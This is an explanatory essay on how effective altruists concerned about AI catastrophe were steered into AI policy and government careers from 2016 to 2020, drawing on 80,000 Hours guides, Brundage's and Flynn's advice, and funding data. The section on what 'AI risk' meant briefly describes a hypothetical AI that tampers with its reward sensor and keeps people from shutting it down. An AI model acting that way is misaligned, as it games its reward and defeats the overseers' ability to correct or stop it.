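# The Move of People Worried About AI Risk into Policy Careers, 2016 to 2020

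## Who was being advised, and what did they believe about AI?

Between 2016 and 2020, a small network of people who feared a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began looking for work in government, think tanks and policy research. Most of them came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the best ways of doing good. Before then, the usual advice to people in the network who asked how to help with AI was to do technical research on making it safe, or to fund that research. Career advisers in the movement changed that advice, based on beliefs about AI that few people outside the movement shared.

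### The organisations

The advice came mainly from 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that grew out of effective altruism and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It published "problem profiles", which scored the world's problems against one another, and "career reviews" of particular lines of work. In 2017, it published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, and its research director, Robert Wiblin, interviewed Brundage for the first episode of its podcast, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017). Readers of the guide could use a form to request one-to-one coaching, and the coaches offered introductions and news of vacancies that employers had not yet advertised. 80,000 Hours (2020) later wrote that arguments for AI work, made by it and other effective altruists, had moved millions of dollars and many careers,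 but it did not say how many careers.

Brundage worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which supplied much of the network's thinking. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), from which many of these people learned the subject. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI.

A growing share of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. A September 2016 article, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and that it had moved AI risk close to the top of its priorities that year.

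### What "AI risk" meant

The fear concerned future AI, not the systems of 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the foundation was worried about "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings on a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he sorted the gravest dangers into accidents and misuse.

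He used "accident" to mean serious harm that nobody intended. This could happen because programmers specified a slightly different goal from the one they had in mind, or because a system that behaved well in testing met conditions that the tests left out. His example began with a program that learns Atari games by trial and error, using the game score as its reward. A far more capable learner with access to the real world might discover that the surest way to get a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it, and then to keep people from shutting the system down. Early tests would not reveal the problem, because the system would not yet be capable of finding this strategy. People in the field call this losing control of AI, and they use "alignment" to mean preventing it by making an AI's goals match what people intend.

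An authoritarian government or a terrorist group could misuse an AI system even if it worked properly. Karnofsky saw almost no limit to the damage if AI sped up the development of other powerful technologies.

Competition makes either danger worse. Brundage told Wiblin that safety measures might slow a system down or make it less capable, in which case a company or country afraid of losing its lead would be tempted to skimp on them. When every developer does this, it is usually called a race to the bottom. Brundage cited a mathematical model of such a race by Armstrong and colleagues at FHI, though he thought there was reason to be more optimistic than its assumptions allowed.

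In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017), who managed Open Philanthropy's AI grants, separated misalignment risks, which depend on whether AI systems reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors respond to advanced AI. The distinction helps explain the move into policy that followed, because better mathematics might fix a system's goals but would not stop rival companies or armies from racing to develop AI.

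### Why they ranked it so high

Effective altruists commonly compare problems by how much is at stake, how little attention they get and how much good extra work would do. In a 2017 problem profile for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin put numbers on all three. He estimated a 1 to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years. Fewer than 100 people in the world worked directly on preventing it, on a budget of roughly $10 million a year. He guessed that doubling the effort would cut the existing risk by about 1%.

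Those figures imply that another $10 million a year would lower the chance of catastrophe by between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is small, but it would benefit everyone alive, as well as the later generations that many effective altruists also count, so the spending looked like one of the best bargains available.

Most of the inputs were guesses, though. Wiblin used a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. Of the 29 who replied, more than half thought it more than 50% likely that by 2050 AI would do most human professions as well as a typical person. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and called his own view highly debatable. He also thought a globally catastrophic accident was unlikely, given the precautions people would take. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake humans gradually, with no single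 actor ever gaining decisive influence. Wiblin replied to doubters that people buy fire insurance without being sure their house will burn. The comparison holds only if working on the problem would reduce the risk, and Wiblin conceded that nobody knew how hard the problem was.

The claim that AI safety was neglected had better support. Wiblin estimated that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI as on making it safe.

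### The default path

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) described the "main opportunity" as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics aimed at keeping AI in line with human intentions. An 80,000 Hours career review from the same period, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*, was a little broader. It divided the work into technical research, forecasting and strategic research, with room for economists and historians. But every branch was research, and the review listed companies, universities and non-profits as employers, but not government.

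The review suggested that candidates for technical work should be able to do well in a top 20 doctoral or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. Donating was the obvious alternative, but Wiblin reported in 2017 that the field had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. This left committed people without the mathematics in an awkward position, though Wiblin listed strategy and policy research as the second-best way to help and also mentioned publicity and support roles.

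Spending followed the same order of priority. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives estimates for organisations working explicitly to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines:

| Year | Technical safety | AI strategy | All spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95m | $0.80m | $1.75m |
| 2015 | $2.35m | $0.93m | $3.28m |
| 2016 | $4.66m | $1.50m | $6.56m |
| 2017 (forecast) | $5.66m | $2.14m | $9.09m |

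Strategy's share fell from 46% in 2014 to 23% in 2016, even as its budget nearly doubled. These numbers are rough, because the industry figures are based on conversations with researchers and an assumed cost of $300,000 per person, and the estimates leave out people working on near-term AI policy. AI Impacts said strategy probably lagged because it was harder to specify how someone should train for non-technical work.

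### The hope for one careful team

The preference for technical work went back to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant reliably good for humanity.

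Its founders expected such a machine to improve very fast. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues took the idea from I. J. Good. In 1965, Good proposed that machines able to make themselves smarter would keep finding further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considered what an intelligence explosion would mean for strategy. He classified plans by how many people have to cooperate. A local plan needs one determined group with money, a majoritarian plan needs most people to cooperate, as with a law that most AI developers obey, and a unanimous plan fails if anyone defects. He thought laws could help if no single AI could do global damage. But he considered sharp jumps in intelligence more likely,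 in which case the first AI past some threshold would determine the outcome for everyone. In one of his scenarios, a fast AI took about a week to go from solving protein folding to controlling its own molecular machinery. In his view, the task was then to get Friendly AI right once, in one place, before anyone else built something worse. He also judged it vastly easier to raise $100 million than to bring about global political change.

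Governments have very little to do in that scenario. They move too slowly to matter during the jump in AI capabilities, and the work beforehand is mostly theory.

Yudkowsky still held much the same view five years later. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he told Karnofsky and two other critics that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He allowed that MIRI need not build the first safe AI itself, but said it would have to come from a project far more careful than any he could see. In the same meeting, MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said he had shifted his focus from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013 because nobody else was going to make the technical progress, and because technical problems attracted stronger thinkers and more academic interest.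 He said FHI and other groups could handle strategy.

People disagree about how many shared the one-team plan. A late-2025 essay, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, describes it as MIRI's central plan around 2013 and argues that it was a bad one even given what people knew then, since a small team could never have been confident enough to launch such a system and most of the world would not have trusted it to try. A commenter who had known MIRI researchers for a decade instead remembered their aims as progress on alignment, a large public research field, and saner decision-makers. The whole network probably never shared the plan, but it did help make alignment theory look like the work that mattered.

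Karnofsky was not a follower of MIRI and had his own reason to be wary of regulating AI. In 2016 he thought regulation would probably be unhelpful or worse, because it could slow down useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. He still wanted institutions with policy expertise to start studying the question, even if they ended up arguing against regulation for the foreseeable future.

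### The labs in 2017

By 2017 the organizations most likely to build advanced AI had far more money than MIRI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned DeepMind, a London laboratory that Brundage described as probably the largest group in the Western world working on general machine intelligence. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional at the board game Go in October 2015 and one of the world's best players five months later, which some experts had expected to take at least another decade. Google had a second large AI group, Google Brain. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon also worked on AI, as did Baidu and Tencent in China.

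OpenAI, the newcomer, began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to make AI safe. Technology investors and executives committed over $1 billion to it, more than 100 times what Wiblin expected the whole world to spend on AI safety in 2017, though this compares a total pledge with a single year's spending.

Few people inside these laboratories worked on safety. According to estimates published by AI Impacts, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. MIRI had seven research fellows. Several leading researchers had already left non-profits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI, so the technical career path increasingly led to the companies whose conduct worried people.

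Brundage told Wiblin that computing power and talent were now so concentrated that an unknown outsider had practically no chance of overtaking the leaders. This made the one-team plan less likely to work, but Brundage took some comfort from it, because a small number of developers might agree to be cautious in the last stages of development. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2017) told an effective altruism conference in Boston that AI could profoundly destabilise international politics, and called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy".

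### The advisers' vocabulary

Most of the terms in the career advice come from Brundage. He defined AI policy as the analysis and practice of society's decisions about AI, and chose "society" over "government" because companies and other bodies make these decisions too.

Short-term AI policy covers problems that society already faced in 2017, such as liability for driverless cars, biased algorithms and automated surveillance. Long-term AI policy covers problems that arise only, or mainly, when AI is far more advanced, such as loss of control or a destabilising contest between great powers. Brundage guessed that less than 10% of all AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems. He warned that the distinction was not sharp, since "long-term" issues would arrive early if AI progressed faster than expected. AI strategy research, the study of how humanity can best handle the arrival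 of very advanced AI, is mostly long-term.

Policy researchers work out what should happen, and policy practitioners make or carry out policy in governments, companies or campaigns. One person can do some of both, but practitioners need somewhat stronger social skills.

Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make someone more useful later. An internship in Congress teaches people how decisions get made and who makes them, which Brundage thought they could not learn from books, though it does not by itself make AI safer. Career capital was very important to his advice in 2017 because he could not yet tell which posts would matter. He expected that carrying out long-term policy, as opposed to researching it, would not become especially critical for years.

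## What did career advisers tell people to do in 2017?

Two documents from 2017 set out the advice to prepare for policy work. Brundage's guide came out on 7 June, a day after the podcast about it. On 27 September Carrick Flynn, who recruited staff for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, posted *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. Both men wanted more people to prepare for work on AI policy but admitted that many of them would find little to do straight away. They had commented on each other's drafts, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it separately.

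80,000 Hours kept editing the guide after 2017. The version now online links to interviews from 2018, an article on US policy from 2019 and a forum post from 2022. It also carries a warning that the content is probably out of date. The podcast transcript is better evidence of what Brundage was recommending in June 2017, and it includes many of the guide's main points.

### Why the work seemed urgent

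Brundage argued that policy and strategy were no less important than technical safety research and, by 2017, relatively more neglected, because the number of technical researchers had grown so quickly. He gave three reasons for starting this work at once. Solutions could take a long time to implement. Some questions would be easier to settle while AI was less advanced and fewer people had fixed opinions or interests to defend. And he could not rule out sudden advances, since nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive.

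These are good reasons to study the questions early, but they do not show which job a particular person should take. His estimate that less than 10% of AI policy work was long-term does not show this either, because a field can be short of people and still have no useful work ready for newcomers. He thought short-term policy work could be useful preparation, since some of the same policy tools might later apply to more powerful systems, and people working on an existing problem can be surer that it is real and that they are helping.

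The questions he listed give an idea of the work. On computer security, he asked whether AI would find software flaws more cheaply and reliably than people, and whether governments should subsidise computing power for the institutions that must defend themselves. On autonomous weapons, he asked whether limits would push development underground or towards less responsible groups. On very capable general systems, he asked whether developers should agree beforehand on what counts as a risky deployment, and which of their agreements anyone could enforce.

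Researchers could start on any of these, but there was little in them for a minister to act on. Brundage told Wiblin that the field did not yet have anything "super actionable". He compared it with technical AI safety a few years earlier, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had given people a vocabulary for the problem but nobody had a concrete research agenda. Researchers then wrote those agendas, and the top laboratories began hiring people to work on them. He hoped AI policy would likewise move from general principles to specific proposals over the next few years.

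He sketched one such proposal, in which developers would get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring and followed certain best practices. This would give anyone who wanted to stay at the cutting edge a reason to take part. He stressed that he had not worked it out.

### Where to work

The guide sorted the jobs into four kinds: research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruitment. A recruiter would introduce job seekers to employers and persuade people that AI policy mattered. Brundage thought research then had the most long-term value, because advocates had few good proposals to promote. He expected advocacy to become critical later if the best solution needed many parties to agree.

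For short-term policy he could name plenty of employers, including the think tanks Brookings and RAND, consulting firms, large technology companies and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which deals with drones. He thought this work less likely to have a high impact, because it already got more attention, but a necessary or useful step for many people. His list of places doing serious long-term work had only eight entries, and he called it nearly complete. Not all of them certainly date from June 2017:

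| Place on the list | Evidence that it was part of the 2017 advice |
|---|---|
| GovAI, Oxford | A later edit. In the podcast Brundage named FHI, where GovAI began |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | He named both in the podcast |
| DeepMind | Its opening for a policy researcher was the one vacancy he singled out in the podcast |
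| OpenAI | He and Wiblin discussed policy jobs there |
| Google Brain | He praised its staff's safety work in the podcast, but did not discuss jobs there |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank | None in the podcast |
| Center for a New American Security, Washington | None in the podcast. A reader of Flynn's post mentioned its AI programme in September 2017 |
| Belfer Center, Harvard | None in the podcast. The entry describes its AI initiative as recent |

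No government department is on the list. Brundage wrote that it was unclear where in government such work would fit best, and suggested the defence and intelligence agencies and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had published a report on the future of AI in 2016. In the podcast he told Wiblin that he would have recommended the White House office, but the Trump administration had not yet nominated anyone to run it and nobody knew what the administration wanted to do about AI.

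Wiblin said he often met very able people who wanted to work on the subject but had hardly anywhere to apply. Brundage advised them to look widely, including at university posts and technology policy jobs unrelated to AI, and to expect more openings. Three years earlier, people had also worried that there would be no jobs in technical AI safety. Brundage thought this worry had put off some graduate students shortly before the laboratories started hiring.

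Brundage could give only general directions to people who wanted to carry out long-term policy. He named the legislatures and executives of leading countries, the United Nations, the European Commission and the main AI companies. Within the US Congress, he suggested working as an analyst for a relevant committee, such as the one on science, space and technology. Other things being equal, the more senior someone was in a government or a major AI company, the better their chance of deciding policy as AI matured. He saw jobs in state and local government mainly as a way to gain experience, except in places such as California, whose laws might set an example for others. He expected it to be years before jobs carrying out long-term policy mattered much, so people without strong credentials had time to acquire some.

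### Ways in

Brundage wanted people to know at least one discipline well and a little about many others. Many people already in AI policy had trained in law, which helps with detailed rules and with finding the tools a government could use. Political science offers well-studied parallels, such as nuclear arms races and international cyber-conflict. He thought AI policy had too few national security experts. He suggested that undergraduates consider combining computer science with political science, public policy or economics. When Wiblin asked about doctorates, Brundage said they opened up more jobs, especially in universities, but took time that people could spend on other things.

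He recommended fellowships as the main routes into American government. He listed the American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowships, which place people with technical backgrounds in Congress and the executive branch, along with the Presidential Management Fellowship, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the White House Fellows. In Britain he suggested working as an assistant to a member of parliament, at the business department, or through the Civil Service Fast Stream. He said political campaigns would teach speech writing and coalition building. The science fellowships are certainly 2017 advice, because he also recommended them in the podcast, where he added that a fellow would not necessarily end up in the right place to solve AI policy problems.

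People coming from policy had to learn about AI. One adviser suggested they read roughly three AI papers a week until they could keep up in a casual conversation with AI researchers at a conference, even if they could never write such a paper. He was more excited about people moving from AI into policy, since strong technical knowledge was rare in policy work.

Wiblin warned that someone could rise steadily in politics and still end up on a committee with no say over AI. Brundage replied that no single job commits a person permanently, and that people should move when their committee becomes less relevant. The guide also told people to be ready to enter or leave government when power changed hands. This advice works well enough for a 25-year-old, but it is harder to follow for someone who has spent ten years becoming senior in one office, because they would lose some of that standing by moving.

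The guide's appendix suggested a way for people drawn to research to find out whether they were good at it. In it, Nick Beckstead, who researched and funded AI work at Open Philanthropy, answered career questions. He thought it reasonable for a smart, very self-directed person to spend 50 to 500 hours on one of the open questions, or between just over a week and about three months of full-time work. They could apply for a grant if they needed money. He also advised them to talk to as many people as they could who had thought hard about the issues.

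Beckstead most wanted answers to three questions:

- how to ensure the safe deployment of AI systems with a very broad range of abilities;
- what the most plausible or important routes to transformative AI were, and how companies, governments and researchers could realistically respond to each;
- which milestones would best track progress towards transformative AI, and how likely each was within 5, 10 and 15 years.

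When asked for the biggest breakthrough in AI policy so far, he gave two reasons to worry about AI rather than a policy. The first was that very fast progress might give one person, group or AI system a decisive advantage over everyone else. The second was that alignment might be hard and that someone has to solve it before superintelligent AI arrives. He knew of few academics who could supervise a doctorate in the area and called Dafoe the best bet.

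He also thought that skill at office politics was likely to be very important for practitioners and less essential for researchers. Beckstead's trial project would not show whether someone had that skill. For a would-be official, the nearest equivalent to the project was an internship, which takes longer to arrange and requires an employer to agree.

### Why most people had to wait

Flynn started from the view that the big questions in AI strategy were vague and depended on one another. They included whether one group or several would end up with the most powerful AI, how open research should be, and how countries could slow an arms race. He called the work of turning such problems into questions that others can study "disentanglement research", a term he made up for the post, and gave Bostrom as the model of someone who does it well.

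Ben Garfinkel, who commented on the draft, gave the clearest example. AI might improve steadily, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution, or jump suddenly from its 2017 level to better than human at nearly everything, or follow some path in between. With a good list of such scenarios, researchers could say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. They did not yet have a good list. Hanson, Yudkowsky and the engineer Eric Drexler had struggled even to explain their different pictures of the future to one another.

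Flynn thought that very few people could do this work, and that the only good sign someone could was that they had already done it successfully. He had tried it himself and failed, and his best advice on method was to read around, find a topic and "do magic".

From there the argument runs in four steps:

1. Until researchers untangle the questions, nobody knows which policies are good. Flynn could not say whether governments should loosen or tighten intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory, or make developers strictly liable for accidents.
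2. A wrong policy is hard to undo. A group that has just lobbied successfully for a law will struggle to pass the opposite one, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Apart from a few safe recommendations, people should therefore hold back.
3. This leaves most recruits, even extremely talented ones, with no direct way to contribute yet.
4. They should use the time to build up skills and reach positions of influence, so that they can act together once researchers know what to recommend.

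The fourth step depends on a guess about timing. If the research took a long time and AI advanced quickly, there might be only a short period to put the right policies in place, and the work would need many capable people who had already trained for it. Flynn especially favoured influential posts in the US federal government, even for people with a low chance of getting one, because the benefit would be so large. He also mentioned lobbying, electoral politics, grantmaking, think tanks and policy jobs at technology companies.

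The second step applied to instincts as well as laws. Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue tentatively that openness, antitrust law and campaigns against autonomous weapons might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and greater corporate concentration might be good. He found these arguments very counter-intuitive and did not endorse them, but he used them to argue that rules of thumb from ordinary politics might fail in AI policy.

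Flynn made exceptions for people who could help immediately. FHI wanted proven disentanglers, people who knew Chinese politics or the Chinese machine learning community, people with high-level experience in diplomacy or defence, and experts in forecasting, international relations, law or quantitative social science. It also needed administrators, with four operations jobs to fill within months. Flynn himself had started in administration about two years earlier, when he flew from the United States at four days' notice to spend three weeks as a temporary office manager.

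### What governments could safely be told

Flynn thought people could confidently recommend only three or four things to governments. The first three were to fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. The fourth, which was tentative, was that countries could fund joint research projects in relatively neutral places. These projects would be strongly committed to the common good and open to any country that wanted to join.

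Only the first of these was close to something a finance ministry could put in a budget. The next two stated aims without saying how to reach them. Brundage made a similar point in a comment that Flynn printed in his endnotes, saying that people "knew" arms races were probably bad, but could imagine many ways of preventing them and had no way yet to pick the best. He also had doubts about the fourth, because a big new international project might create new opportunities for information to leak and make AI more of a political issue. Governments could instead give money or computer hardware to existing developers that agreed to inspection, though he saw drawbacks in that too.

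An official who followed Flynn's advice in 2017 would therefore have started work with a few aims and been told to wait for the others.

### What reviewers and readers doubted

Flynn recorded his reviewers' disagreements in the endnotes. Some questioned whether disentanglement was as central as he claimed. He thought the underlying dispute was about how many well-defined questions remained and how much the answers would contribute to sound policy. If there were many such questions, ordinary researchers could work on them and far fewer people would have to wait. One reviewer disliked his sample of important questions, and another thought his list of safe recommendations might be controversial.

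Jade Leung, another reviewer, noticed that he had left out a stage. Between deciding on a strategy and carrying it out, someone has to compare the laws and other mechanisms that could put it into effect. This weakens the claim that most people had to wait, because this policy research is a job for lawyers, economists and political scientists, and much of it does not need a philosopher like Bostrom.

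Readers' main complaint was that they could not tell what disentanglement research was. One searched the websites of FHI and MIRI for the word, found nothing, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. Another said the post had made him aware of the problem but then put him off helping with it. He proposed a short essay test so that people could find out whether they had a talent for the work. The term survives in the forum's wiki, where the entry on *Disentanglement research* repeats Flynn's definition and his one example, Bostrom.

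A reader who knew the medical world objected to effective altruists theorising about AI strategy. He wrote that ten smart effective altruists theorising about medicine would produce nonsense that anyone with years of experience could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are just as complicated. He concluded that the field needed people who had worked inside such institutions, and that newcomers should join or deal with these institutions even if the work was less important at first. Another reader asked why effective altruists were trying to work out AI strategy themselves when they could ask outside experts.

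In one long reply, a writer who claimed an inside view of Washington argued against holding back. The writer agreed that early mistakes can be hard to correct but said the same was true of delay. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before, Washington policymakers had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks on AI that month, and think tanks were hiring. If people worried about long-term risk offered no proposals, the writer argued, others would, and they would gain the reputation and contacts that bring influence later. Early proposals would also let people criticize ideas before anyone enacted them, and people could learn from small, reversible mistakes while the stakes were lower.

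This seems to me the strongest reply, because Flynn's second step compares a bad policy with no policy, and governments were not going to wait for FHI to finish its research before acting. The fear is also odd because a network too weak to get a law passed does little damage by recommending the wrong one. So the danger Flynn described would become serious only once his readers had the influence he was urging them to seek.

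### Where the two differed

Brundage and Flynn agreed that research came first, that practitioners should build career capital, and that nobody could yet say where the decisive posts would be. They disagreed about how many people could be useful in the meantime. Brundage told Wiblin that there was plenty of room for people who could read widely and summarise what others had written. Someone without a technical background could, for instance, study how authoritarian states use surveillance. Flynn thought the problems had to be untangled first and that only a handful of people could do it.

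Brundage and Flynn also saw time in government differently. Brundage thought it would teach people how policy gets made and might let them influence decisions as they came up. Flynn wanted people in place for a later mobilisation. He hoped they would form a strong career network within effective altruism and keep in touch with its organisations, so that they would hear once the research showed what to do. Brundage's guide recommended local effective altruism groups but had no such plan for acting together.

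Both documents gave a young lawyer much the same practical advice: get a degree, an internship or a fellowship, meet people in the field, and look for a post with influence. They differed on what the lawyer was supposed to do there. Brundage thought the work might be useful from the start, while Flynn thought most of the benefit depended on events that had not happened yet.

### Would the answers come in time?

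Taking a policy job and waiting works only if researchers find good policies before governments and companies make the important decisions. Otherwise, the people in those jobs have no agreed policy to push for when the decisions are made.

For several years, few answers emerged. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), the head of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance looked back over hundreds of hours of discussion with other experienced people. ("Longtermist" refers to the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.) They agreed very little on which goals were worth pursuing, and did not even agree on whether faster or slower progress in AI would make a catastrophe less likely. He wrote that agreement might have declined over the previous few years, perhaps partly because more people had joined the discussion. *The longtermist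 AI governance landscape*, an overview from January 2022, likewise reported that researchers saw very little clarity on the questions that determine which goals to pursue.

The uncertainty had eased slightly by the time the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made AI regulation a popular subject. In *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, 80,000 Hours still saw a lot of uncertainty about the best strategies, but thought that parts of the field might be starting to agree on some ideas. That was at least five years after Flynn's post, which is now labelled "No longer endorsed". The label has no date or explanation, so it is unclear which part of the argument he gave up.

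The career advice had hardly changed by 2021. The 2021 essay recommended building credibility through many years of service to prepare for an "AI crunch time" when people would make the most important decisions. The reasoning was close to Flynn's, even though the research he was counting on had not produced a clear direction. Neither Flynn nor the 2021 essay set a date or a test for deciding that the answers were not coming and that people should act on their best guess, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the plan.

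In one change from the earlier advice, the 2021 essay advised most people who wanted to do strategy research to work first in a key government or a top AI laboratory, ideally both, because they needed to know in detail what those institutions could and could not do. The reader with medical experience had argued for this in 2017. This is a better reason to take a government job early, since the person in the job helps to find the answers. Later, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* reversed Flynn's diagnosis, describing implementation as often a bigger obstacle than a lack of good ideas.

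People already in government could also act without knowing the right AI policy. *AI and policy 1/3*, another post on the forum, suggested that leaders who could not tell which measures would help with transformative AI should give future decision makers better incentives and resources. Brundage's recommendation that governments employ some people who understand AI is similar. Such modest measures would be useful under most of the scenarios that Garfinkel wanted someone to list.

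### Would people still be there, and want the same things?

The wait could last decades. The guess in the 2021 essay was that a crunch time, if one came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. The plan suits a crunch time near the middle of that range, because someone who was 25 when Flynn wrote would be 33 in 2025, and probably too junior to decide much, and 68 in 2060, and probably retired.

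Over such a period people change jobs, have families and change their minds. They also take on the habits of the place where they work, and an official who wants promotion has to serve the priorities of ministers and managers. Flynn advised people to stay active in the community by going to its meetings and reading its forums. That may keep them informed about new research, but neither Flynn nor Brundage offered evidence that it would preserve their aims through a long career, although the argument depends on it. Some changes of mind would be improvements, since a person who drops a favourite policy after seeing how a department works may have learned something that the researchers at Oxford could not.

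A simple calculation with illustrative numbers separates these risks. It assumes an even chance that good answers arrive before the decisions. It also assumes that each recruit has an even chance of holding a relevant post at that time and, independently, an even chance of still having the same aims. The chance that all three go right for any one person is one in eight, so if 80 people follow the advice, an average of ten will be ready to act with an agreed policy. That average combines two very different outcomes. If the answers arrive in time, about 20 people are ready to use them. If the answers are late, about 20 people are still in the right posts with their aims intact, but all of them have to rely on their own judgement.

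Recruiting more people makes up for those who leave or lose interest, but not for research that finishes too late, which affects everyone at once. So the advice also needed to cover what officials should do if they had to decide before the research was finished. For that, the 2017 documents relied mostly on the few safe recommendations and on the good sense of whoever was involved in the decision.

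## Why did the advice turn to the US government in 2019?

Brundage's 2017 guide listed no government departments among the places doing long-term AI policy work. It now tells US citizens to start with 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), which encourages them to aim for senior posts in the federal government. Niel Bowerman wrote the original version of that article, which 80,000 Hours published on 31 January 2019 as *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*.

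### The specialist and his sources

80,000 Hours had decided to put more effort into policy well before the article came out. In 2017 it hired Bowerman as a full-time specialist on AI policy careers. He had worked there in 2013 and had since been assistant director of FHI. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) described AI policy as one of the organisation's highest priorities and one of the most neglected. Bowerman was to find the jobs that most needed people and help fill them. The post was also an experiment in how to give advice. Two or three general coaches would see applicants first and pass some on to specialists. If this worked for AI policy, 80,000 Hours could hire specialists for its other top fields.

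By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had only preliminary data on whether specialist advice worked better. In its *Annual Review* that December, it called policy careers one of the biggest gaps in the effective altruism community and said it wanted to write more about them. It hoped that, with enough growth, it could help build a network of over 100 people working on AI policy. It also admitted it might be overvaluing junior jobs, since it appealed most to people under 30 and senior people were often scarcer.

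When 80,000 Hours announced the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, it listed its sources, who included three senior US government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several people who had advised the government from universities and non-profits. The article also drew on conversations with scientists at top AI laboratories and experts at foundations. These people could explain how officials get promoted and what they do all day. They were less reliable on whether the career is worthwhile, because people who have stayed in government and risen are more likely than those who gave up to think that one official can make a difference.

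The article addressed "thoughtful" Americans, particularly those who had attended a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning, or who could get into one. According to the forum post, everyone else would be unable to get some of the best long-term positions. 80,000 Hours emphasised prestigious degrees because people in Washington often have to judge strangers quickly and rely on conventional credentials. A law degree or master's also lets someone enter an agency above the lowest grades, from which it is very hard to be promoted. The only schools recommended were Yale, Harvard and possibly four others for law, the top six policy schools, and the top ten computer science departments.

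### What certainly dates from 2019

80,000 Hours (2019) last revised the article on 31 July 2023, and the current text quotes speeches on AI that Joe Biden and Chuck Schumer gave that summer. A claim is certain to be from the original only if it also appears in the forum post or another record from the time. The main argument, which appears in such a record, was that the US government would probably be a key actor in the development of advanced AI, that it could cause or prevent a race to the bottom on safety, and that having more officials who understood AI and cared about its long-term effects would make good outcomes more likely.

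80,000 Hours made some of its wording more cautious in 2023. In 2019 it had written that there "is room for hundreds of people" to build the relevant expertise, and in the revision it wrote that there was "potentially" room for them. In the summary, it changed "a chance" of having little social impact over a career to "a significant chance".

80,000 Hours originally wrote that it had seen little engagement by governments with speculative, long-term risks. It later removed that sentence, which survives in an extract on the philanthropy website Giving Compass. The original readers were therefore preparing for jobs on a problem that their future employers had hardly begun to consider. By July 2023, President Biden was saying that managing AI's risks would take new laws, regulations and oversight, so the same career advice had become much less speculative.

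### Why a government job

The current text gives four reasons for choosing this career. The government has great resources and legal powers, individual officials can influence how it uses them, the government is short of people who understand AI, and a government career was already a good option for people who wanted to do good. Even so, 80,000 Hours recommended that readers first take a policy job at a top AI laboratory if they could get one.

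80,000 Hours based the second reason mainly on what officials said about themselves. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it spoke to could describe doing a large amount of good, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars, saving hundreds of millions, or moving billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours had not checked these stories. The officials also said they had more often stopped a harmful policy than caused something remarkably good. This is encouraging for someone entering AI policy, because Flynn had argued in 2017 that nobody yet knew the best policies, and a bad proposal can be easier to recognise than the best policy.

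Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, gave independent evidence of the skills shortage when he spoke to Wiblin in February 2019 for 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He said that political staff in every country he had visited wanted more to read about AI. Companies usually sent a lobbyist who knew little about the technology, while their engineers knew little about how governments make decisions. Clark spent about half his time translating between the two groups. He did this from a company, and he suggested that newcomers write a newsletter on a narrow part of AI policy. Officials' need for expertise was a reason to learn the subject, but people could meet some of that need without joining the government.

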